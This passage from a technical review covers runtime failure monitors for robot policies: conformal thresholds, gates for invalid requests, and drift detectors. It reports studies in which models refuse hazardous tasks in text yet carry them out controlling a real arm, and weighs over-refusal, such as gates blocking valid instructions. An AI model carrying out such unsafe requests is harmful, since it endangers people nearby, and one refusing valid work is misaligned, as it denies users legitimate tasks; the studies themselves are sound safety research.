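To keep this at or below a chosen level α, the maker sets *k* to (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 19 rollouts and α = 5%, *k* is 19, so the threshold is the largest score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses this setup, and 19 is the smallest number of calibration rollouts that allows a 5% limit. The argument does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the policy.

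The false-alarm guarantee depends on choosing the correct rank for the threshold. If the maker treats the ninth-lowest of ten calibration scores as the "90% quantile", the expected false-alarm rate is 2/11, or 18%, instead of 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected quantile like this and therefore calls its error level approximate. The calibration rollouts must also be separate from those used to train the score. Römer and colleagues used the same rollouts for both in FIPER. They acknowledge that this breaks the proof but report that it worked well in their experiments.

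### A threshold that changes during the rollout

Some scores normally rise at certain moments, such as when the gripper closes. Suppose familiar rollouts average 2 while the arm reaches for a mug and 5 while it grasps. A constant threshold has to lie above 5, so it misses a score of 4 during the reach, even though that is twice the usual value. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed conformal bands for whole curves, and several robot monitors now use a one-sided version:

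1. Split the calibration rollouts into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the mean score μ(*t*) at each time *t* and a scale *s*(*t*), which sets how the width of the band varies.
3. For each rollout *j* in the second group, find its largest scaled rise above the mean, *Dⱼ = maxₜ (Sⱼ(t) − μ(t)) / s(t)*.
4. Rank these values and choose a cut-off *q* from them, as for a constant threshold.
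5. Raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds μ(*t*) + *q s*(*t*).

Each rollout again contributes a single number, so the rank argument applies to the whole rollout. With *s*(*t*) = 1 and *q* = 1.5, the threshold is 3.5 during the reach and 6.5 during the grasp. The score of 4 during the reach now raises an alarm.

Setting a separate 5% threshold for every step would not give this protection. If the steps were independent, 99% of successful 100-step rollouts would contain at least one false alarm. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring steps resemble each other. Still, the simple time-varying threshold in FIPER has no guarantee because it treats steps separately.

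A band leaves fewer rollouts for the ranking, and it works best when the robot reaches each stage of the task at about the same time in every rollout. Lee and Har chose a constant threshold because changed conditions can slow the robot down, so at step 50 it may be grasping in one rollout and still reaching in another. When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with a band in eight simulated settings, alarms came earlier in all eight, but overall accuracy improved in only five.

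### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that a new successful rollout, exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, will raise an alarm with probability at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets and new rollouts. The limit stays at α if a robot stops only when two such monitors both raise an alarm, but rises to 2α if either can stop it, because each can add its own false alarms.

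The guarantee does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. Römer and colleagues point out that a similar guarantee for failures would require failure data. Conformal calibration can give a valid 5% false-alarm rate even to a monitor that ignores the robot and draws one random number per rollout as its score, but that monitor will also catch only about 5% of failures. How many failures a monitor catches at a given false-alarm rate depends on its score. If the bad grip on the white mug does not change the score, recalibrating the threshold will not help the monitor detect it.

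### The small-sample problem

Once the maker has recorded ten rollouts and fixed the threshold, the actual false-alarm rate may be well above or below the expected 1/11. It exceeds 20% if all ten calibration scores fall in the lowest 80% of the scores that successful rollouts produce. If the rollouts are independent, this happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. So about one in ten makers who follow the procedure correctly will get a monitor that interrupts more than a fifth of successful rollouts.

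*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that if no scores tie and (*n* + 1)α is a whole number, the share of successful rollouts that raise no alarm follows a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2). More calibration rollouts therefore tend to bring the actual share closer to 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) stresses that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and that unlucky calibration sets fall in its tail.

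| Calibration rollouts | Threshold | Expected false-alarm rate | Chance that the actual rate exceeds 10% | Chance that it exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Largest score | 9.1% | 35% | 11% |
| 19 | Largest score | 5% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 99 | Fifth-largest score | 5% | 2.5% | Under 0.01% |

A short test can't reliably show whether the maker was unlucky. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives the exact distribution of results for a limited batch of new cases. With ten calibration rollouts and ten new successes, three or more of the new rollouts raise false alarms only if the three highest of all twenty scores are new, which has a probability of (10/20)(9/19)(8/18), or about 11%. A measured false-alarm rate of 30% in such a test is therefore compatible with a correctly calibrated threshold.

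*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the false-alarm rates a monitor can guarantee are multiples of 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of successful rollouts used to set the threshold. With ten rollouts, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1/11, unless it never raises an alarm. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 successful rollouts, and a limit of 0.1% needs 999.

Experiments on real robots often fall short of these numbers. Römer and colleagues used ten calibration rollouts for each real task and averaged their results over levels from 10% down to 1%, but ten rollouts can support only the 10% level. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% on real arms, but in five of eight configurations they set the band's width with 12 to 18 rollouts, fewer than the necessary 19. They also found that varying α between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real tasks, because with so few rollouts the threshold often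 stayed the same. Ward and colleagues averaged thresholds from 32 random halves of their normal recordings, which reduces the influence of any one split but adds no new information about rare high scores.

A maker can instead ask for a limit on the false-alarm rate that holds, with a stated confidence, for the particular calibration set recorded. If the threshold is the largest calibration score, being 95% confident that the rate is at most 5% takes n rollouts such that 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means at least 59 instead of 19. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this stronger kind of guarantee and warns that it may no longer hold when the control policy changes. A maker who retrains the robot should therefore recalibrate the monitor.

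### Why leaving the validated conditions breaks the guarantee

Even a thousand calibration rollouts would not remove the main difficulty:

1. The proof that limits false alarms requires the new rollout to be exchangeable with the calibration rollouts.
2. The maker records the calibration rollouts in the validated conditions.
3. Rollouts in other conditions are generally not exchangeable with them.
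4. The limit may therefore fail once the robot leaves its validated conditions, which is the situation the monitor is there to detect.

The first premise is mathematical, although the limit may happen to hold without exchangeability. The second describes usual practice, which some of the remedies below change. Whether the third is true depends on the score. If the encoder ignores colour and the robot handles an orange mug as it would a white one, the scores will be similar and the limit may still hold.

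Exchangeability can also fail while the robot is still within its validated conditions. Ward and colleagues note that robot data are correlated over time, and that hardware and operators' behaviour change. Using one score per rollout deals with correlation between steps within a rollout, but it doesn't help if the maker recorded all the calibration rollouts on one afternoon, with the same mugs and light.

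Defenders of the method can accept the whole argument, because they claim the guarantee only for normal operation. Lee and Har say that their guarantee applies only to successful rollouts in familiar conditions, and they assess changed conditions by experiment. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) places the same restriction on STAC. On this view, an alarm is like a significant result in a statistical test of the hypothesis that the rollout resembles the familiar successes. Alarms are rare when the hypothesis is true, so an alarm is evidence against it. Xu and colleagues interpret their band in this way. A breakdown of exchangeability does not undermine the test, because the test is meant to detect it.

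This is a good defence, but it means the guarantee only limits nuisance alarms in normal operation and does not ensure safety. A test with few false positives may still miss most real changes, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that conditions are normal. An alarm is evidence that the rollout is unusual, not that it will fail, so the orange mug can still stop the robot.

### How the thresholds did in changed conditions

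Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect with one threshold calibrated only on successful rollouts in familiar scenes and another calibrated on successful rollouts in the setting under test. In simulation, the first threshold still worked well after they raised the camera. On the real arms, it raised false alarms when the towel was crumpled or green, in some cases on most successful rollouts. The researchers suggest that the real policies were more sensitive to these changes than the simulated ones were to the raised camera.

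Calibrating in the altered scenes helped, but it took 17 to 20 successful rollouts in each. A robot that encounters a green towel for the first time has no such rollouts. Collecting them also serves as a small test in the new setting, after which the maker may be ready to add green towels to the validated conditions.

FIPER's results show a smaller gap. Römer and colleagues averaged results over levels with a mean of 5.5%, but the monitor raised a false alarm in 16% of successful rollouts when it used a conformal band and required both signals. The tests included altered scenes, which the guarantee does not cover, and the small calibration sets may also have contributed to the gap.

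### Calibrating on perturbed rollouts

If the maker can guess how conditions will change, it can include similar changes in the calibration data. *SAFECAST* does this for the failure predictor from *SAFE*. It adds distracting objects, clutter and different backgrounds, or rewords the instruction, and runs the policy again. It then uses the new rollouts to train the predictor, to calibrate its band, or both.

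They tested the results on a real Franka arm running two VLAs, π0 and π0-FAST, with larger changes that included new objects, new tasks and different lighting. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of alarms that correspond to real failures) with the detection rate *R*:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

The table gives averages over nine levels of α, from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Method | π0 | π0-FAST |
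|---|---|---|
| Always guessing failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| *SAFE* | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Perturbed rollouts in calibration only | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Perturbed rollouts in training only | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| *SAFECAST* (both) | 0.54 | 0.81 |

*SAFECAST* clearly improved on *SAFE* for both policies. Compared with calling every rollout a failure, it scored much lower for π0 and slightly higher for π0-FAST.

The comparison is partly unfair because F1 doesn't count the successful rollouts that a monitor correctly leaves alone. A monitor that always predicts failure has a detection rate of 1 and a precision equal to the share of rollouts that fail. It would never let the robot finish a task, yet its F1 on the π0 rollouts is 0.73, which implies that about 58% of them failed. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) had the same problem in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* when they chose thresholds to maximise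 F1. In 116 of their 864 experiments, the resulting threshold rejected every input.

The average also includes levels that no maker would choose, such as α = 0.9, which permits false alarms in 90% of successes. At α = 0.1, *SAFE* had an F1 of 0.17 for π0 and *SAFECAST* had 0.30. Because the test contained so many failures, scores this low mean that both detectors missed most of them. For π0-FAST, *SAFE* scored 0.63 and *SAFECAST* 0.69. Perturbed training alone scored higher than both, with 0.45 for π0 and 0.77 for π0-FAST.

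Changing only the calibration data had little effect, and at α = 0.05 it slightly lowered F1 for both policies, probably because successes in cluttered scenes have higher scores, which raise the threshold so that more failures go undetected. Training on perturbed rollouts can improve the score itself. This training may not require real rollouts, since a π0 predictor trained in simulation and calibrated on real perturbed rollouts had an average F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on real data.

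The method works best when the changes the maker anticipates are close to those the robot will meet. *SAFECAST* does not claim to restore exchangeability, and it warns that detection may still get worse under changes outside the perturbed set. Adding more kinds of change to that set did not reliably help. In simulation, pooling all the visual and language changes the researchers tried generally did worse than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions.

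### Choosing a threshold without knowing the threat

Dang and colleagues found much the same in a larger study of image classifiers. They tested 24 monitors against nine threats, including unfamiliar kinds of object, blur and deliberate attacks. For each threat, they set the threshold in four ways, using normal images alone or adding examples of that threat, the other eight threats, or all nine.

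Thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on normal images and the one threat the monitor would face. Most of this advantage disappeared when they added the other eight threats, probably because a varied set of threats spreads out the scores of both right and wrong answers. The best threshold for the mixture then suits no single threat. A maker who doesn't know which threats to expect would do better to tune the threshold on normal data alone.

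Dang and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that maximizes √(*R* × *A*), where *R* is the share of wrong answers that the monitor rejects and *A* is the share of right answers that it accepts. On balanced measures, this did better than the common rule of accepting 95% of right answers, which resembles a conformal threshold at α = 5%. But calculating *R* requires examples of wrong answers, which the study had even among its normal images. For a robot, the equivalent would be recorded failures in familiar conditions, which FAIL-Detect and FIPER are designed to do without. The study also covers only single images, so its results may not carry over fully to rollouts.

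### Adjusting the threshold while the robot works

Another approach gives up exchangeability and corrects the threshold after each outcome. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use a number λ that controls how boldly a system acts. After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

*λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ)*

Here ε is the target average loss and η sets the size of the corrections. In the kitchen, λ could be the alarm threshold, with a loss of 1 when the robot drops a mug without an alarm and 0 otherwise. If ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a drop without an alarm lowers the threshold by 0.095 and every other attempt raises it by 0.005. Nineteen increases offset one decrease, so the threshold stays level on average when one attempt in 20 ends in a drop without an alarm.

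Adding up the updates shows why the long-run average is under control. After *t* attempts,

*average loss = ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁) / (ηt)*

The last term shrinks as *t* grows, provided that λ cannot keep falling. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore assume a safe setting, λ_safe, at which the average loss is no more than ε within *K* attempts. If λ starts no more than η below this setting, the average loss is at most

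*ε + [ (λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K ] / t*

If λ starts 0.5 above the safe setting and *K* = 1, the limit for the kitchen robot is 11% after 100 attempts and 5.6% after 1,000. The limit holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary, so it still applies when the robot leaves its validated conditions.

The assumptions are still demanding. A safe setting has to exist, which isn't guaranteed because even stopping can be unsafe. The robot also has to observe each loss. It can count the mugs it drops without an alarm, but after stopping for an alarm it can't tell whether the attempt would have succeeded. The rule can therefore limit missed failures but not false alarms, and a robot that stops every time would meet that limit.

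All the experiments were simulations. In one, which used a single crowd scene, a robot crossed a square among recorded pedestrians. It reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision when the corrections were large enough, but hit a pedestrian with the smallest corrections tested. An earlier method, which used conformal prediction to mark out areas where pedestrians might go, took 25 to 27 seconds and had a collision at every setting tested.

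A guarantee on the long-run average loss may be acceptable for dropped mugs but not for collisions with people, because the rule becomes more cautious only after a loss has occurred and gives no protection against the first one.

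## Requests outside the robot's validated tasks

Monitors that score images, actions, prediction errors or the chance of success can miss a request to microwave a sealed tin of soup, because the scene may look ordinary and the robot may do exactly as it was told. The maker never tested this task, but none of these monitors has that information.

### Six kinds of request

| Kind | Example in the kitchen | What would reveal it |
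|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "Put the mug away", with three mugs on the counter | The scene and the person's intention |
| False premise | "Load the blue mug", when there is no blue mug | A search of the scene |
| Physically impossible | "Put the roasting pan in the mug" | Sizes and basic physics |
| Beyond the robot's abilities | "Check whether the milk smells off" | A list of the robot's sensors and skills |
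| Unsafe | "Microwave this sealed tin" | Knowledge of hazards |
| Feasible but unvalidated | "Load the soup bowls" | A record of what the maker tested |

These kinds of request can overlap. The request to microwave the tin is both unsafe and unvalidated. It is unambiguous, the tin and the microwave are both there, the tin fits, and the arm can press start, so a feasibility check would accept it. A check for known hazards could flag the request involving the tin but not the one involving the soup bowls, which pose no obvious danger.

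The last kind needs a record because the scene, the instruction and the robot's abilities can be the same whether or not the task has been validated. Suppose two makers sell the same robot with the same policy, but only one of them has tested it with soup bowls. If both robots receive the same request to load soup bowls in identical kitchens, only the one from the maker that ran the test should do it. The benchmarks below don't test this kind of request, only those that should be ruled out because of the scene, the robot's abilities or a safety concern.

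### VLAs start moving anyway

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six policies with empty, meaningless and impossible instructions in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. With an empty instruction, every policy moved the arm in all 200 attempts. Five of the six completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94% of attempts, and π0.5 most often put a bowl on a plate. Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data, which pair every instruction with a movement. Some developers also delete steps where the robot stands still, so the policy has no example of waiting.

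They also gave two versions of a VLA called GR00T N1.7 impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Both versions started moving every time, and they completed one of the ordinary tasks in 61% and 73% of attempts. The instruction did determine which task they did, since they carried out valid instructions for a different task in the same scene in 92% and 96% of attempts.

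If a scene suggests only one task, the wording of the instruction may matter even less. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that made nearly the same movements for a string of random letters as for an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the dressing, the policy grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood.

A policy's failure to carry out a faulty instruction does not show that it detected the fault. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight VLAs in simulation on 1,413 faulty instructions, each with and without an added prompt to check the premises. The instructions contradicted themselves, named absent objects, described false spatial relations or asked for something physically impossible. Each attempt was paired with one in which the same policy started from the same position but received a valid instruction. Without the added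 prompt, π0.5 still completed the original task in 77% of attempts with faulty instructions, compared with 95% with valid ones. For OpenVLA, the rates were 23% and 79%.

Hou and colleagues then looked at attempts in which the policy failed with the faulty instruction but succeeded with the valid one. They measured how similar the gripper's paths were over the first 20 actions:

*similarity = exp(−D / (σL))*

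*D* is the total distance between matched points on the two paths, *L* is the number of matches and σ is 10 cm. Across the eight policies, the average similarity ranged from 0.65 (an average gap of 4.3 cm) to 0.85 (1.6 cm). Some similarity is inevitable because both paths start at the same point and 20 actions cover little ground. The gripper's approach to the original object is a better sign of persistence, and on average it still made 59% to 74% of its usual approach. A monitor that looks for unusual movement would therefore have little to detect early on.

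### Planners usually comply too

Some robots use a vision-language model as a planner, which turns a request into steps before the policy acts. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether such planners decline requests they should not carry out. The team had a vision-language model list the objects in each of 1,250 images from five robotics datasets, then used fixed rules and templates to produce 6,069 requests of the first four kinds in the table above.

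The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification in 39% of cases. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, did so in 16.5%. On average, the models declined 41% of requests for missing objects but only 2.6% of requests that could refer to several objects. They usually picked one of the objects instead. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4 Mini declined 14.2% of requests with reasoning turned off and 9.8% at the highest setting.

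On a sample of 1,000 requests, Gemini Robotics-ER's refusal rate rose from 18% to 94% when the prompt included an explicit policy on when to decline and an example of each category. But the benchmark contained only requests that should be declined, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%. The result doesn't show how many valid requests the model would refuse with the same prompt.

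Unsafe requests need separate tests, because a model that refuses in a chat may comply when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models five hazardous tasks, each with one wording. The models refused 72% of the requests in text, but they refused in only 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the gripper of a real two-armed robot.

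In a task much like the sealed tin, the instruction was to put a can on a burner, and the can held compressed air. In the 174 runs where a model complied, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, though the same models cited these hazards in text. Poor vision does not fully explain this, because in simulation the models refused the task in 51 of 70 text samples that named the objects, but never when they controlled the robot with the same list of objects.

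### A gate in front of the policy

The most direct way to use a record of validated tasks is to add a gate that checks each request against the record before the request reaches the policy. The simplest gate checks only that there is an instruction. Jang and colleagues calculated that this gate would still let through "do something" and "xxx". With those instructions, five of their six policies completed tasks about as often as with no instruction.

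They also built a gate that needs no list. It asks the policy for one action chunk with the given instruction, *a*, and another with an empty instruction, *a⁰*, and computes the average difference over the *H* steps:

*d = (1/H) Σᵢ ‖(aᵢ − a⁰ᵢ) / s‖*

Here *s* scales each part of the action by its usual variation. The robot stays still unless the difference *d* exceeds a threshold set from the policy's random variation. For one version of GR00T, the threshold was 1.18, and the median *d* was 0.23 for "do something" and 2.67 for valid instructions.

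For five policies, this gate held the robot still in at least 96% of attempts with empty or meaningless instructions, and wrongly blocked no more than 5% of valid instructions. For π0.5, it blocked 22% of valid instructions, mostly for three tasks. One of these was the task π0.5 tends to do without an instruction, so the two chunks would naturally be similar. The gate also can't detect an unvalidated task, because a clear request to microwave a tin changes the robot's actions just as a valid request does.

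A gate that checks requests against a task list may refuse "put the cups in the dishwasher" because the list has "load the mugs", if it accepts only exact wording. If it matches by meaning, it may pass on wording that the policy handles badly. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time for "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time for "switch on the hot plate". In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success with paraphrased instructions ranged from 51% to 82% across released policies. Refusing a paraphrase can therefore be justified, because the maker's test results may hold only for the wording it tested.

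A sensible compromise is to match the request to a validated task by meaning, then send the policy the wording that was tested. Watts and Cui similarly use a language model to rewrite instructions, following rules learned from which phrasings worked. This raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on the tasks it was fine-tuned for.

Matching by meaning can also let through requests the robot wasn't validated for. "Heat the soup" may be on the list because the maker tested it with an open bowl, but the soup in front of the robot may be in a sealed tin. Each entry therefore has to include the objects and conditions as well as the task, and the gate has to check them against the camera image.

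### A policy trained to refuse

In *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot system to refuse defective instructions. A vision-language model reads the request and the image, then produces either an "act" token, whose internal features guide a smaller policy, or a "reject" token, which stops the robot. They built a dataset of 14,412 defective instructions, mostly by changing words in valid ones, such as "blue block" to "orange block" when no orange block was present. The defects concerned an object's appearance, size or shape, its presence, the requested motion, safety, or relevance to the scene. They set aside only 159 of the instructions for testing.

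Each simulated test began with a defective instruction, followed by five valid tasks in unfamiliar wording. The table gives the average number of valid tasks completed in a row, with and without the defective instruction. The gate used GPT-4o to screen requests sent to a small policy of the kind RationalVLA builds on.

| System | Valid instructions only | Defective instruction first |
|---|---|---|
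| Small policy alone | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o gate and small policy | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 |

RationalVLA completed the most tasks, but the defective instruction reduced its score by about 9%, about as much as it reduced the gate's. Its advantage comes mainly from understanding unfamiliar wording, not from better refusal. The same is true of the tests on a real arm. With valid requests alone, which included phrases such as "Elevate the Citrullus lanatus specimen" for lifting a watermelon, RationalVLA completed 85% of tasks and the gate completed 17%. When a valid request followed a defective one, they completed 80% and 8%.

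These scores don't measure how often either system refused a valid request. The gate's score for valid instructions is the policy's score without the gate, which assumes that GPT-4o never blocked a valid instruction. Song and colleagues report that LLaVA, another model they used as a gate, sometimes confused unfamiliar wording with defective instructions.

Trained refusal may also cover only the kinds of request seen in training. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T to stay still when the instruction was empty, vague or random. In 1,800 attempts with these instructions, the robot never completed a task, though its arm often drifted. It maintained its success rate on paraphrases of valid instructions. But when the instruction named an object that was not present, the robot moved every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of attempts.

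Telling a VLA to refuse does not replace training it to do so. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six policies, and one policy's success on valid instructions fell from 75.5% to 1%. When Hou and colleagues prompted the VLA π0-FAST to check the premises of requests, it pursued faulty requests less often, by 21 percentage points, but its success on valid ones fell by 39 points.

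Even if a policy is good at refusing unvalidated tasks, the maker has to retrain it and repeat its tests whenever a new task is validated. With a gate, the maker can add the new task to the gate's list instead.

### A planner that asks or gives up

A planner can ask which mug the person means, as the earlier method KnowNo does when several actions remain plausible. If the request rests on a false premise, such as an object that isn't there, the planner may have to search before it can answer. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in scans of real buildings, where a simulated robot had to go to a room and either identify an object or answer "not found". Half of the requests named an object that wasn't there.

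Su and colleagues found that adding a "not found" answer to a standard navigation model could make it stop searching too soon, because its training examples don't clearly show when a search is complete. That model saw 70% of the objects in the room on average, while their own system, designed to search more thoroughly, saw 82%. Yet the two gave the correct answer in about 63% and 64% of the attempts that reached the right room, and always giving the same answer would be right about half the time. In 56% of the cases where the second system wrongly answered "not found", it had failed to reach the room. The kitchen robot could make a similar mistake by reporting that there is no blue mug after looking in the wrong cupboard.

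Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, lets the cost of each mistake decide whether a robot acts, asks or refuses. A language model estimates the probability that a request is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Carrying out an unsafe request costs 20 points and asking about it costs 2. Asking about a clear request costs 1 and refusing it costs 4. If a request has a 90% chance of being clear and a 10% chance of being unsafe, the expected costs are:

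- **Act:** 0.1 × 20 = 2.0
- **Ask:** 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1
- **Refuse:** 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

The robot therefore asks. It would act only if the chance of danger were below 1 in 19, or about 5%. That limit may be too high for a tin that could burst, but a manufacturer can lower it by raising the penalty for unsafe actions.

In tests with three small language models, the method carried out none of 142 unsafe requests. The tests used written descriptions of each scene, so the models did not have to detect hazards in images. The method also needed good probability estimates. When it relied only on a vote among ten sampled answers, it never carried out a clear request in two of six model set-ups. In one of these set-ups, all ten answers correctly judged the request clear in 42 cases in new surroundings, but the robot would have asked a needless question each time.

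Asking resolves an ambiguous request because the person knows which mug they meant, but their answer about an unvalidated task adds nothing to the maker's test results. If the robot asks about the tin and its owner replies "yes, go on", the tin may still burst. Derner penalizes questions about unsafe requests partly because a person who insists may persuade the robot to go ahead.

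## Gradual change from ageing sensors and worn parts

A robot can leave its validated conditions because its own parts age, even if its requests, objects and room stay the same. Lenses get scratched, gripper pads wear smooth and joints loosen. Engineers call this slow change drift. *Hybrid Model-Data Fault Diagnosis for Wafer Handler Robots* (2024), a study of robots that move silicon wafers, contrasts a belt that breaks with an arm that gradually tilts. The tilt poses no immediate danger, but the robot's owner still needs to know about it.

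A threshold applied to each score separately is poorly suited to detecting drift because it ignores the scores that came before. Twenty slightly high scores in a row are good evidence that something has changed, even though each one means little by itself.

### Adding up small changes

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954, keeps a running total of these small excesses. Let *zₜ* be the score of rollout *t*, measured in standard deviations above the familiar average. The update is

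*Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)*

The allowance *k* absorbs ordinary variation, and the monitor raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a limit *h*. Common settings are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

Suppose the kitchen robot's novelty score averages 10 in familiar rollouts, with a standard deviation of 2, and an alarm goes off only when a single score exceeds 16. Steam then slowly fogs the lens.

| Rollout | Score | *z* | *z* − 0.5 | Running sum |
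|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 13 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 2.5 | 2 | 6.5 |

No single score reaches the threshold of 16, but the sum passes 5 at the eighth rollout. Lowering the single-score threshold to 13 would have raised an alarm two rollouts earlier, but it would interrupt about 7% of ordinary rollouts if their scores are Gaussian.

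With these settings, a CUSUM chart that detects both rises and falls averages 465 readings between false alarms, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. A chart that detects only rises averages about 930, compared with about 740 for the single-score threshold of 16. If the average score rises by one standard deviation and stays there, CUSUM takes about 10 rollouts to raise an alarm, while the single-score threshold takes about 44.

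These figures assume that the maker knows the average under familiar conditions exactly. An average taken from ten calibration rollouts is typically wrong by about a third of a standard deviation. If the estimate is too low by that much, false alarms occur roughly once every 95 rollouts instead of once every 930.

Factories have long used the test, mainly to find gradual shifts (Maghsoodloo, 2013, *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*). It also has its own part in *Control charts*, an ISO standard, which may make it easier to justify to an inspector than a learned monitor. However, it detects lasting change of any kind. If the owner replaces all the white mugs with orange ones, the sum may cross its limit even though the lens is clean and the robot works properly.

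### Betting that something has changed

CUSUM needs a single score, and a poor score may hardly respond to fog. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, instead train a small network to find whatever has changed, then bet on its guesses:

1. The monitor takes one image from the latest rollout and one from a set of original images that it has kept aside.
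2. It shuffles them, and the network guesses which is more recent.
3. The monitor bets 46% of its imaginary money, at even odds, that the guess is right.
4. If its money reaches 100 times the starting amount, it raises an alarm. Otherwise, it adds the new image to the network's training data and repeats the process after the next rollout.

If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than a coin toss, however it was trained. The money is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. After *n* bets with *S* right guesses, a starting amount of 1 has become

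*M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n*

Each right guess multiplies the money by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so 13 right guesses in a row are enough to raise an alarm. In a fair game, the chance of the money ever reaching 100 times its starting amount is at most 1 in 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% over the whole test, not per rollout. In 300 simulated trials without any change, the monitor raised two false alarms.

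Luo and colleagues tried the method on a free-flyer, a robot that imitates a spacecraft by floating almost without friction on a granite table. The robot used a camera to steer towards a docking target, and after each rollout the researchers covered a little more of the target with a white strip. The monitor raised an alarm at rollout 21, and the robot first failed at rollout 30. Two older martingale tests gave no warning before the failure. The result shows that early warning is possible, but a single sequence is not enough to estimate how often it would occur.

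A record of successes and failures would have given no warning here. Luo and colleagues compare this to a bolt that slowly loosens but holds until it falls out. They also say that their monitor isn't meant to stop a robot mid-rollout, because it needs evidence from several rollouts to distinguish a lasting change from a rare event.

The betting rule has two weaknesses. First, at this stake, the money grows in the long run only if the network is right more than 62% of the time, so a very faint haze might never trigger an alarm. Second, the monitor tends to lose money while nothing is wrong. After 100 normal rollouts with 50 right guesses, it has about six millionths of its starting amount and needs 44 right guesses in a row to raise an alarm, instead of 13 at the start. The free-flyer test avoided this problem because the damage began as soon as the betting did. A maker could restart the bet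 every month, but each restart adds up to another 1% chance of a false alarm. CUSUM avoids these losses because its sum never falls below zero.

### A failing sensor or a new environment?

An alarm is more useful if it also suggests what to repair. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run one betting monitor on the system's input images and another on its outputs, such as the estimated distance from a target. They expect a failing camera to change mainly the images, because the robot still follows its usual paths, and a new environment to change both the images and the outputs.

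On the free-flyer, the researchers simulated sensor degradation by adding noise to images from a working sensor, increasing the noise by one unit at each step up to 50. The monitor detected the degradation after a mean of 23.45 iterations, when the noise was almost half its maximum strength, compared with 31.9 iterations for an older martingale test. When the researchers changed the environment by moving the robot's starting position, the means were 18.20 iterations for the monitor and 58.3 for the martingale test. Neither method raised a false alarm.

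In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the image monitor and the output monitor both eventually raised an alarm whether the sensor had degraded or the environment was new, so the diagnosis depended on which alarm came first. For sensor degradation, the image monitor took 15.5 iterations on average and the output monitor took 26.2. For a new environment, the image monitor took 22.7 and the output monitor took 16.4. The first alarm gave the right diagnosis in every trial.

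Diagnosing the fault correctly made the repair much more effective. Noise raised the aircraft's mean squared position error from 0.17 to 0.89. Replacing the sensor reduced the error to 0.18, while retraining on recent images, which would be the right response to a new airport, reduced it only to 0.43. The distinction may be less clear for a kitchen robot, because a fogged lens can almost immediately change the movements a learned policy outputs.

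### Checking the camera and the arm directly

A monitor can also check the camera itself, since some policies depend heavily on clean images. In simulation, sudden sensor noise cut one policy's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3% (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *LIBERO-MAX*).

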